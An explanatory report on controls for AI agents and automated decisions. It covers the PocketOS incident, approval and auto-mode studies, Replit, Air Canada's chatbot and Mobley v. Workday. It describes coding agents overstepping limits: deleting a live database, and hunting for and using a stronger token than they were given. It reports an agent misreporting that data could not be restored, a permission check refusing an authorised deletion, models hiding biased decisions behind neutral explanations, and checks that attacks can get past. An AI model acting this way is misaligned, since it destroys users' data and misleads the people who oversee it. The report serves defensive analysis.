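Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes deleted in its dashboard. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13. In that support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window covered only dashboard deletions. Railway therefore knew about the difference but did not treat it as a fault until an agent deleted a customer's live data.

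### Five failures

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. News reports called this a confession. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, which may be wrong. The explanation at least fits the events, since the task was in staging and the deleted volume was in production.

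The other four failures don't depend on the agent's explanation. The token granted far more access than its purpose required. Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The backups PocketOS could see were in the same volume as the data. The rules against destructive actions existed only as text in the agent's context.

Those rules also had a gap. The one the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. It did not cover deleting a volume through a hosting company's API. A person would probably understand the rule's purpose and apply it to databases too, but a company should not depend on a model to do so.

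### Least privilege: a weaker token

If the token had worked only in staging, Railway would have rejected the deletion request. Crane writes that every Railway token effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but admits that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. Both agree that this token could do much more than Crane needed.

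Crane needed a token that could change domains but not delete storage. Limiting the token to one environment would not have been enough if the domains belonged to the live service, because it would then have needed access to production, where the database was. He now argues that hosts should let customers limit tokens by operation as well as by environment.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) applies least privilege to the list of tools that an agent can use. The paper's software hides a dangerous tool until the task requires it and a trusted source, such as the user, has authorised it. An agent summarising an email, for example, is not given the tool for deleting one.

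The software also prefers safer ways to reach a goal. Each step costs one point, and an irreversible step costs an extra 4λ points, where λ expresses how cautious the company wants to be. With the default λ = 2, a plan that consists of one deletion costs

1 + 2 × 4 = 9 points,

so the software would choose any plan of up to eight harmless steps instead. In a simulated benchmark, it eliminated unauthorised access to high-risk tools and still let agents finish tasks that required them. The protection collapsed when planted text could forge the authorisation.

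This method alone would not have helped PocketOS. It works only if the agent can act solely through the tools on its list, but a coding agent usually has a command line and can use it to send any request to any service. Railway's newer connection for AI tools has the same limitation: it offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, but an agent that finds a stronger token on the developer's computer can bypass it. PocketOS needed to keep that token out of the agent's reach as well as limit what the token could do.

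### Action checks: rules in code

Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that the services an agent uses must enforce the limits. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested this by giving coding agents a one-page file of rules and separately placing a gate in front of a simulated service. The gate was ordinary code that blocked and logged forbidden requests. One test resembled the PocketOS incident, with an expired credential, a more powerful token nearby and a command that destroyed data.

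In five of the 90 tests with the gate, agents attempted something forbidden. Three of those five were without the rules file and two were with it. The gate blocked every forbidden request. In seven of 45 comparable tests without a gate, where agents had a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, none of these tests gave agents the rules file without the gate, so the experiment did not measure how well the rules work alone.

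The rules may have had some effect. In all five tests without the rules file, one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found. With the file, it tried to use one in only one of five tests, and the gate stopped it. But one rule conflicted with the programming tasks, and OpenAI's Codex followed it, which reduced its score on hidden tests from 99% to 68%.

At PocketOS, the agent guessed which environment the volume belonged to. A check in code could have looked this up in Railway before passing on the deletion, and refused unless the volume was in staging. CaMeL's checks on where data came from address a different problem, instructions planted by outsiders, which played no part here.

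Such a check has to work on every route to the service. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted a branch of the code twice, even though the user's screen showed 14 active rules blocking certain commands. In another case, software loaded a folder's rules only when the agent opened files with one tool, so edits made from the command line skipped them. Checks can also block actions that a user has authorised. Codex's desktop app refused to delete files despite the user's explicit permission, and its only explanation was that a policy had blocked the command.

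Cursor has had similar problems. Crane says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A company should therefore test a safeguard like this by attempting the forbidden action on something disposable.

### Trial runs

The text of a command does not always show what it will do. A command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete source code in another, because each project has its own file that defines the command.

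Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, a system that runs each command before judging it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which passwords the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something safer.

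Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 development tasks with hidden dangers, and on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each of those 102 tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command. Some of the results were:

| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm with hidden behaviour | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
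| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In this comparison, auto mode used an OpenAI model as its judge, so its figures may differ from those of Anthropic's product. Caper's own judge did much worse without the report of effects. Harm on the hidden-behaviour tasks rose to 17.6%, and the judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

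Caper would have been less useful at PocketOS because the damage happened on Railway's computers. With the network off, the report would have shown only an attempt to contact Railway, and the judge would have had to infer from the text of the request what it would do. A snapshot of the developer's workspace could not have restored the volume on Railway.

For remote services, the host has to provide the trial run. Railway already does this in its dashboard, where users can review pending changes before they take effect. A preview of this deletion could have shown that the volume belonged to production and that its backups would also be deleted. That would have corrected the agent's guess if a person or program had been required to read the preview before the deletion could continue.

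### Delayed deletion and separate backups

The 48-hour delay that Railway later added would have prevented most of the harm even if every other safeguard had failed. Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost two days to undo it. A delay works the same way whether the deletion comes from a careless employee, a faulty script or an agent acting on a planted instruction, and nobody has to predict which action will be harmful.

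But the delay covers only the operation it is attached to. An agent that logs in to the database and empties every table has not deleted the volume, so the host may have nothing to undo. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a routine command to update a database also removed three of its tables. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, cannot be undone.

Backups protect against more kinds of damage if they are on different storage from the data, so that deleting a volume cannot remove them, and require a different credential, so that one stolen or misused token cannot give access to both. The backups PocketOS could see met neither condition. Railway's offsite copies survived, but PocketOS could not see or restore them itself, which is why its customers had to work without their records for so long.

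A company also has to decide how often to make backups and how many to keep. Because the backup was three months old, PocketOS at first lost three months of reservations. A daily backup would have limited the loss to a day. Keeping only the latest copy is risky because damage can spread to it. In one incident in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, an agent saved a corrupted file that then reached the backups. A company can only know that a backup works by restoring it now and then.

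### How carefully people check

Requiring human approval would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the person reviewing it had noticed that the volume was in production. Evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that people often miss such details.

Auto mode is an automated replacement for approval prompts. Anthropic's first account of it, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. But many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off.

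Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers became less careful as they worked. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

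The prompts would also have added little to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and developers may pay more attention when their company's database is at risk. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent work without interruption. Still, a second comparison gave a similar result. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This was not a controlled experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

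Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to approve a single action, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Approving a plan in advance would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent deleted the database in response to a problem that came up during the work. The agent would also have had to ask for approval whenever it departed from the plan.

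### How often automated checks are wrong

Auto mode uses a language model to check each action that could do real damage. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks the actions it flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

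Published miss rates vary widely:

| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the check | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% |
| Actions outside the scope of a vague request, three products | 54% to 93% |

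The first four rows are Anthropic's figures for auto mode. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The last row comes from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. These products also blocked some authorised actions, and the test found no significant evidence that they could tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Their judgements were inconsistent too. When Claude Code's check was run three times on the same 24 unauthorised actions, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

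The rates differ so much mainly because the tests measure different things. Recognising that a command is destructive is fairly easy, but determining whether "clean up the old branches" permits deleting a particular branch on a shared server is harder. Anthropic found that in most of its own misses, the model recognised the danger but read too much permission into something the user had said. A company can make permission easier to check by naming what the agent may change, for example "delete only volumes in the staging project".

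The PocketOS agent broke two of auto mode's rules by searching for another credential and by deleting something the user had not mentioned. A check of this kind would probably have flagged at least one of these actions, but a 17% miss rate is too high for a company to rely on it to protect the only copy of a database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November, but the configuration for HIPAA customers starts with manual approval. If hospital staff approve prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers did, that exception will add little protection for patients' records.

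### Reviewing 200 actions out of 10,000

Companies can make human approval more effective by asking for it less often. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a month and 2% of them are irreversible, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to customers. Then

10,000 × 0.02 = 200

actions need a person's review. With 21 working days in a month, that is nine or ten a day. At three minutes each, the reviews take ten hours a month.

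Reviewing all 10,000 actions with the same care would take 500 hours, or about three full-time employees. One person reviewing them all would have to handle about 476 approvals a day, and Anthropic's testers were missing 95% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

The company also has to pick out the right 200. A language model with auto mode's error rates would let about 34 irreversible actions (17%) go ahead without review and send about 39 harmless ones (0.4%) to review. A fixed list in code is more predictable, but it must cover what an action does as well as which tool the agent uses. At PocketOS, a list of tool names would have classified the deletion only as "run a command". The service that carries out the action can more easily detect a deletion, whichever program requests it.

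Making more actions reversible shortens the queue. If 120 of the 200 actions are deletions and the host keeps deleted data for 48 hours, the company can let the deletions run without review and check only the other 80, about four a day. Someone should still look through the list of recent deletions while the data can be restored.

Reviewers need enough information to judge each request. Crane's team would have learned little from a prompt to approve the deletion of a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits. A useful prompt would give the environment, the date the data last changed and the location of the latest separate backup. The approval should also come through a channel the agent cannot use, such as an employee's phone. Typing a volume's name to confirm its deletion makes a person pause, but an agent can supply the name as easily as it supplied the ID.

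### Replit and the Swedish television series

Replit, which offers a coding agent, had a similar incident in July 2025. Its agent deleted a live database during a trial by the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. As at PocketOS, the prohibition was only a written instruction. The agent then reported that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so the agent no longer has to tell them apart.

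Lemkin and Crane both received wrong information about recovery at first, Lemkin from the agent and Crane from Railway's dashboard. After a deletion, a company should check with the host before giving up on the data or overwriting what is left.

A third case turned out not to involve AI. On October 14, 2026, TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeated a claim by the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent had erased the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Five days later, Priestley's (2026) *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but editors had to edit the season again. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* confirms that the season will not air until 2027.

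The correction matters to anyone who counts AI incidents from news reports, because a dramatic first version can spread further than the denial. A person deleted this series, and delayed deletion and working backups could have saved it, so both are worth having even in a company that uses no agents.

### Who answers for an unchecked statement

Agents can also cause losses by telling customers something false. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for a mistake by the airline's chatbot.

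After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused the reduction because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the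 chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who lost money because of a false statement. But under its reasoning, companies are unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming their software. PocketOS's customers dealt with PocketOS, and most had probably never heard of Cursor or Railway. The decision doesn't settle how PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic should divide a loss among themselves, which would depend largely on their contracts.

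A filter for personal data would not have caught the chatbot's mistake, and neither would an injection filter, because nobody had attacked the chatbot. Air Canada could have used ordinary code to answer refund questions with the exact text of its policy page. It could also have had a person approve any promise of money before it reached the customer, though Moffatt would then have had to wait for an answer.

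## Mobley v. Workday: automated screening and biased decisions

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that the complaint named no employer. Mobley wants to hold a supplier liable for software that other companies use to choose their staff, whereas Air Canada was held liable for a chatbot on its own website. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

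### What Mobley alleges and how Workday responds

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises Mobley's allegations. He is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. While he was a contractor at Hewlett Packard, he applied for a job there that matched the work he was already doing, and was rejected the next month. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read it.

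Mobley claims that Workday's tools learned from biased data. He also says that some employers required personality tests on which people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse, and that the tools used the results.

Workday denies discriminating and describes itself as a software vendor whose customers decide whom to reject. It told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify traits such as race, age or disability.

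A hundred rejections are a reason to investigate, but they prove little alone. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If Mobley had that chance each time and the outcomes were independent, he would fail 100 times in a row with a probability of

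(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04%.

But if his chance was 2% each time, because he applied for popular jobs or his CV had a common weakness, the probability would be about 13%. His record alone is consistent with either a biased tool or low chances for other reasons, so telling them apart requires data on many applicants.

### What the court has decided

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024, she allowed part of the amended complaint to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim.

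US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then rejects everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be responsible, she reasoned, because its program took no part in the choice. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

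Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that if agents could not be liable either, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday intended to discriminate, because he had alleged no specific facts to support it, but she let his disparate impact claim proceed. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, regardless of intent. To win, Mobley has to show the disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

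Chang argues that the ruling on agents is secure because it rests on the words of the statute and long-standing common law. But in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Neither step repealed the statute, so applicants can still sue even if the government does not.

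The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, though they must sign up to take part. They qualify if they applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but did not recommend them. The employer must also have received the AI's result, unless the software rejected them automatically.

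One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The order left open which labels count as a recommendation. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test Mobley had to meet at this point a low bar.

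In July 2025 the judge added applicants scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, to the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

### The dispute in late 2026

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to represent Black applicants, women and people with disabilities in a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age, whose members would then have to sue individually. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

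Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says the challenged features came from two different companies, were trained on different data, and work only if a customer switches them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

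Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down, so their accounts will contain rejections whatever the software did. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced, both at employers with the feature on and at employers with it off.

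Workday may know more about this than the plaintiffs do. In June 2026, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running list of news on the case. The results could favour either side.

| Question | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, if the facts are as Mobley alleges |
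| Can job applicants bring age claims without proving intent? | Yes in this court, though two appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Dismissed for lack of specific facts |
| Did the AI score the people who joined? | Disputed |
| Did the tools put older, Black or disabled applicants at a disadvantage? | Undecided |

### How a neutral system makes biased decisions

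Even if Workday's tools do not identify race, age or disability, as the company states, they could still disadvantage a protected group, because other information about applicants correlates with those traits.

Some of these traces come from past decisions. Suppose a company has hired mostly recent graduates for 20 years, and trains a model to find applicants who resemble its successful employees. The model learns that successful employees have short work histories, and gives lower scores to people with long ones. The training data has no information about how well the people the company never hired would have done. The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces in this way, which Workday disputes. Mobley's complaint also cites an abandoned Amazon hiring algorithm that disadvantaged women.

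A model can also use a proxy for a trait it never receives. Mobley's complaint lists postal codes, colleges and membership of certain groups as proxies for race. His CV gives his graduation year as 1995, which anyone can use to estimate his age. The judge suggested using graduation years to identify the applicants over 40 who should be told about the case. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs added gaps in employment and medical leave as proxies for illness in an amended complaint.

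Deleting every proxy would often remove useful information. A long work history reveals age, but it also shows experience. An employer therefore has to ask whether a detail helps predict job performance, and whether another measure would do so with less effect on a protected group.

Language models can also introduce bias because they have learned associations between names, places, colleges and groups of people from large amounts of text. Such a model can treat two names differently even if it was never given past hiring decisions.

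### Why an output filter cannot see it

The filters in earlier sections look for specific content in a text, such as a planted instruction or a card number. A biased rejection may contain no such content. A system can send "We have decided to proceed with other candidates" or rate a skills match "fair" whether or not its decision was biased. No filter could detect the bias from that one output, because the unfairness depends on how the system treated other applicants.

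The adverse impact ratio compares those people. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a screening tool advances 60 of 200 applicants under 40 and 36 of 200 applicants aged 40 or over:

60 ÷ 200 = 30%

36 ÷ 200 = 18%

18% ÷ 30% = 0.6

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.6 is well below that. To reach 0.8, it would have had to advance 48 of the older applicants, 12 more than it did.

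A low ratio shows the company where to investigate, but not why the rates differ. The older applicants may have lacked a qualification that the job requires, or a recruiter may have advertised the post in a way that attracted poorly matched older candidates. A low ratio also does not prove that the employer broke the law, because an employer can defend a practice that the job requires.

A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out bias either. Suppose a CV screen, an online test and an interview each have a ratio of 0.9. Each passes separately, but older applicants get through all three at 0.9³, or about 0.73, of the younger applicants' rate. A good average can also hide a very low ratio for one job or office.

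Sample size also affects how likely a gap is to arise by chance. If the tool gave both age groups the same chance, a gap as large as 60 against 36 would arise less than 1% of the time. If a small firm had 20 applicants in each group and advanced six younger and four older ones, the ratio would be 0.67, below the guideline, but chance alone would produce a gap of at least two people more than half the time. With one more older applicant advanced and one fewer younger one, the ratio would be 1.

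Large numbers cause the opposite problem. If a tool advances 10,000 of 100,000 younger applicants and 9,500 of 100,000 older ones, the ratio is 0.95, which looks acceptable. But chance would almost never produce that gap, and about 500 older applicants may have lost an opportunity. A company should therefore report the ratio, the number of people in each group and a test of whether chance could explain the difference.

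All of this requires data on which group each applicant belongs to, which the plaintiffs' expert in Mobley's case lacked. Employers often avoid collecting such data or remove it for privacy, and the kind of redaction hospitals use would also remove it. A company can keep applicants' ages and other traits in a separate file that the screening model cannot read, and join them to the decisions only for an audit.

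### Experiments with language models

Researchers can test for bias more directly by giving a model the same CV twice and changing only a detail that suggests race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changing the names on 111 real CVs from IT workers and asking models whether to offer an interview. Each request included one of four instructions against bias, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

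With only the CV and a simple request, the instructions brought the difference in interview rates between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, a model anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was about 12 points.

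The models consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected were the cause.

This is the opposite of the racial bias that Mobley alleges, but it does not refute him, because the experiment did not test for age bias or test Workday's tools, which may work quite differently. The direction of the bias makes little difference to an employer's legal risk, since US law prohibits racial discrimination against applicants of any race.

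Karvonen and Marks cite a large earlier study by An and colleagues (2025), which included job descriptions and locations and found smaller race and gender gaps, of 1 to 2 points. They also cite evidence of bias against candidates with disabilities. Their own test left out the detailed job descriptions that most real screening systems would include, so the 12-point figure is better evidence that a gap can appear than of how large it usually is.

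The same gap in percentage points is also a larger relative difference when few people pass the screening. A ten-point gap gives a ratio of 0.83 if the pass rates are 60% and 50%, but 0.5 if they are 20% and 10%.

### Which remedies worked

Instructions against bias removed the gap in simple tests but failed when the request looked more like real work. Testing a model with a short prompt therefore does not show how it will behave once an employer adds its own hiring policy.

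Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap when the request included Meta's details. But the gap returned when Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed. Every explanation gave a plausible reason based on the applicant's experience, and none mentioned race or gender, so a filter that searched them for prejudice would have passed them all.

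Removing names also failed to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous CVs. Some CVs named Howard University or Morehouse, Mobley's own college, and others named Georgetown or Emory, whose students are mostly White. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was a large part of the cause, although a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

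That internal change was the remedy that worked best. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for text about Black people and for text about White people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that corresponds to race. They then adjusted every list:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the list lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups average 4 and −2, the midpoint is 1, so the formula sets v · u to 1 for every applicant and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The researchers made the same adjustment for gender.

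The remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. On a general knowledge test, two of the four models lost less than half a point, and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. The method also reduced the bias from college names, although the researchers had found the race direction in a separate set of artificial examples. An earlier, related method by Nguyen and Tan had cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the request changed.

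An employer can use this method only if it or its supplier can change the model's internal calculations. A customer that rents a commercial model normally cannot. The test covered only two racial groups and two genders, so it provides no evidence about age or disability. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. However, an employer can repeat the name-swapping test on its own system with any model, using its real instructions and job descriptions.

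### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially help to decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports adverse impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not have to cover age or disability, so a tool could pass and still disproportionately reject older applicants, as Mobley alleges Workday's tools do.

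Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but employers have had little reason to expect one. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one that broke the rules. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The law's scope adds to the problem, because an employer publishes nothing if it decides its tool does not substantially help with decisions, and outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

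Connecticut has taken a different approach. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, its SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools even if no law requires an audit.

Colorado's law is less settled. In March 2026, HR Dive reported that a state law due to take effect at the end of June would require employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. The legislature had already postponed the law once, so employers should check its current text and start date.

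The EU's AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is in use. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, but its laws on discrimination and data protection already apply.

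An audit that combines results from hundreds of a vendor's customers may reveal little about one employer with unusual jobs or applicants. The privilege ruling in Mobley's case also suggests that a vendor that tests through its lawyers may be able to withhold the results from customers. An employer can address both problems with a contract that requires the vendor to share its test results and supply the data the employer needs to calculate its own ratios.

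### Does human review help?

Workday's main defence is that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions. In a 2025 order, the judge treated this as only a partial answer, because software can take part in a decision without making it alone. For example, if a recruiter with 500 applications opens only the 40 that the software labelled "strong", the recruiter decides which of those 40 to pursue, but the labels have excluded the other 460 even though the software rejected nobody.

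A recruiter who reads every file still sees only one applicant at a time, so a pattern of bias is as hard for the recruiter to detect as it is for a filter. The model's explanations won't help if they are as neutral as those in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

People also tend to follow the software's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they did too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not choosing their own colleagues, and experienced recruiters may be more sceptical. But the result resembles the approval of dangerous commands by Anthropic's testers, and recruiters get less warning than those testers did because a biased score looks the same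 as an unbiased one.

Human review works better when the reviewer judges the application before seeing the score. Each quarter, a company could randomly select 150 rejected applicants under 40 and 150 aged 40 or over, hide the software's labels, and have recruiters decide which of them deserved an interview. If the recruiters chose eight younger applicants and 18 older ones, the tool may be overlooking good older candidates, and the company should investigate. The recruiters may share the tool's bias, so hiding names and graduation years would make the check more reliable, though it would not remove every clue.

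Reviewing 300 files a quarter is manageable even for a company that receives tens of thousands of applications. Someone at the company also needs the authority to switch the tool off and reopen past rejections if the check finds a problem. Giving applicants the right to request a review can correct individual mistakes, such as a degree the software misread. But few people will appeal a rejection that gives no reason, and those who do may not be the ones most harmed by the tool.

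## Which control addresses which risk

No single control is enough for all four risks, so a company has to match its controls to the ones it faces.

### How the eight cases differ

LlamaFirewall and CaMeL are defences, so their rows describe the attacks that still get through.

| Case | Attacker needed? | Where the harm shows | Can it be undone? | What fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | One answer | No, once data has left | Filters, and a permission (the browser's address list) |
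| LlamaFirewall | Yes | One action | Depends on the action | Filter |
| Contest and FrontierBreach | Yes | One action, which the agent may not mention | Depends on the action | The model's training |
| CaMeL | Yes | One false value | Depends on the action | Permission, if the policy allows too much |
| Copilot and confidential email | No | One summary | Mostly, if nobody passed it on | Permission (a rule the code skipped) |
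| Health records under HIPAA | For theft, but not for a missed name | One note | No | Filter (redaction) and process (contracts) |
| PocketOS | No | One deletion | Yes, after a delay | Permission |
| Mobley v. Workday | No | Many decisions together | Partly | Process, if the allegations are true |

In the three cases that needed no attacker, the weak point was a permission or a process. Filters fell short where software had to interpret free text, whether to spot an attack or to find a patient's name. The eight cases are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

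A company should consider whether harm can be undone when deciding where to spend its money. Railway restored PocketOS's data, so a delay and a separate backup can make up for a failed check. But nobody can recall a health record that a thief has copied, so the controls on such data have to work before it is copied. A biased rejection of a job applicant can be only partly reversible, since the company can reopen the decision but someone else may already have the job.

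### Nine controls and four risks

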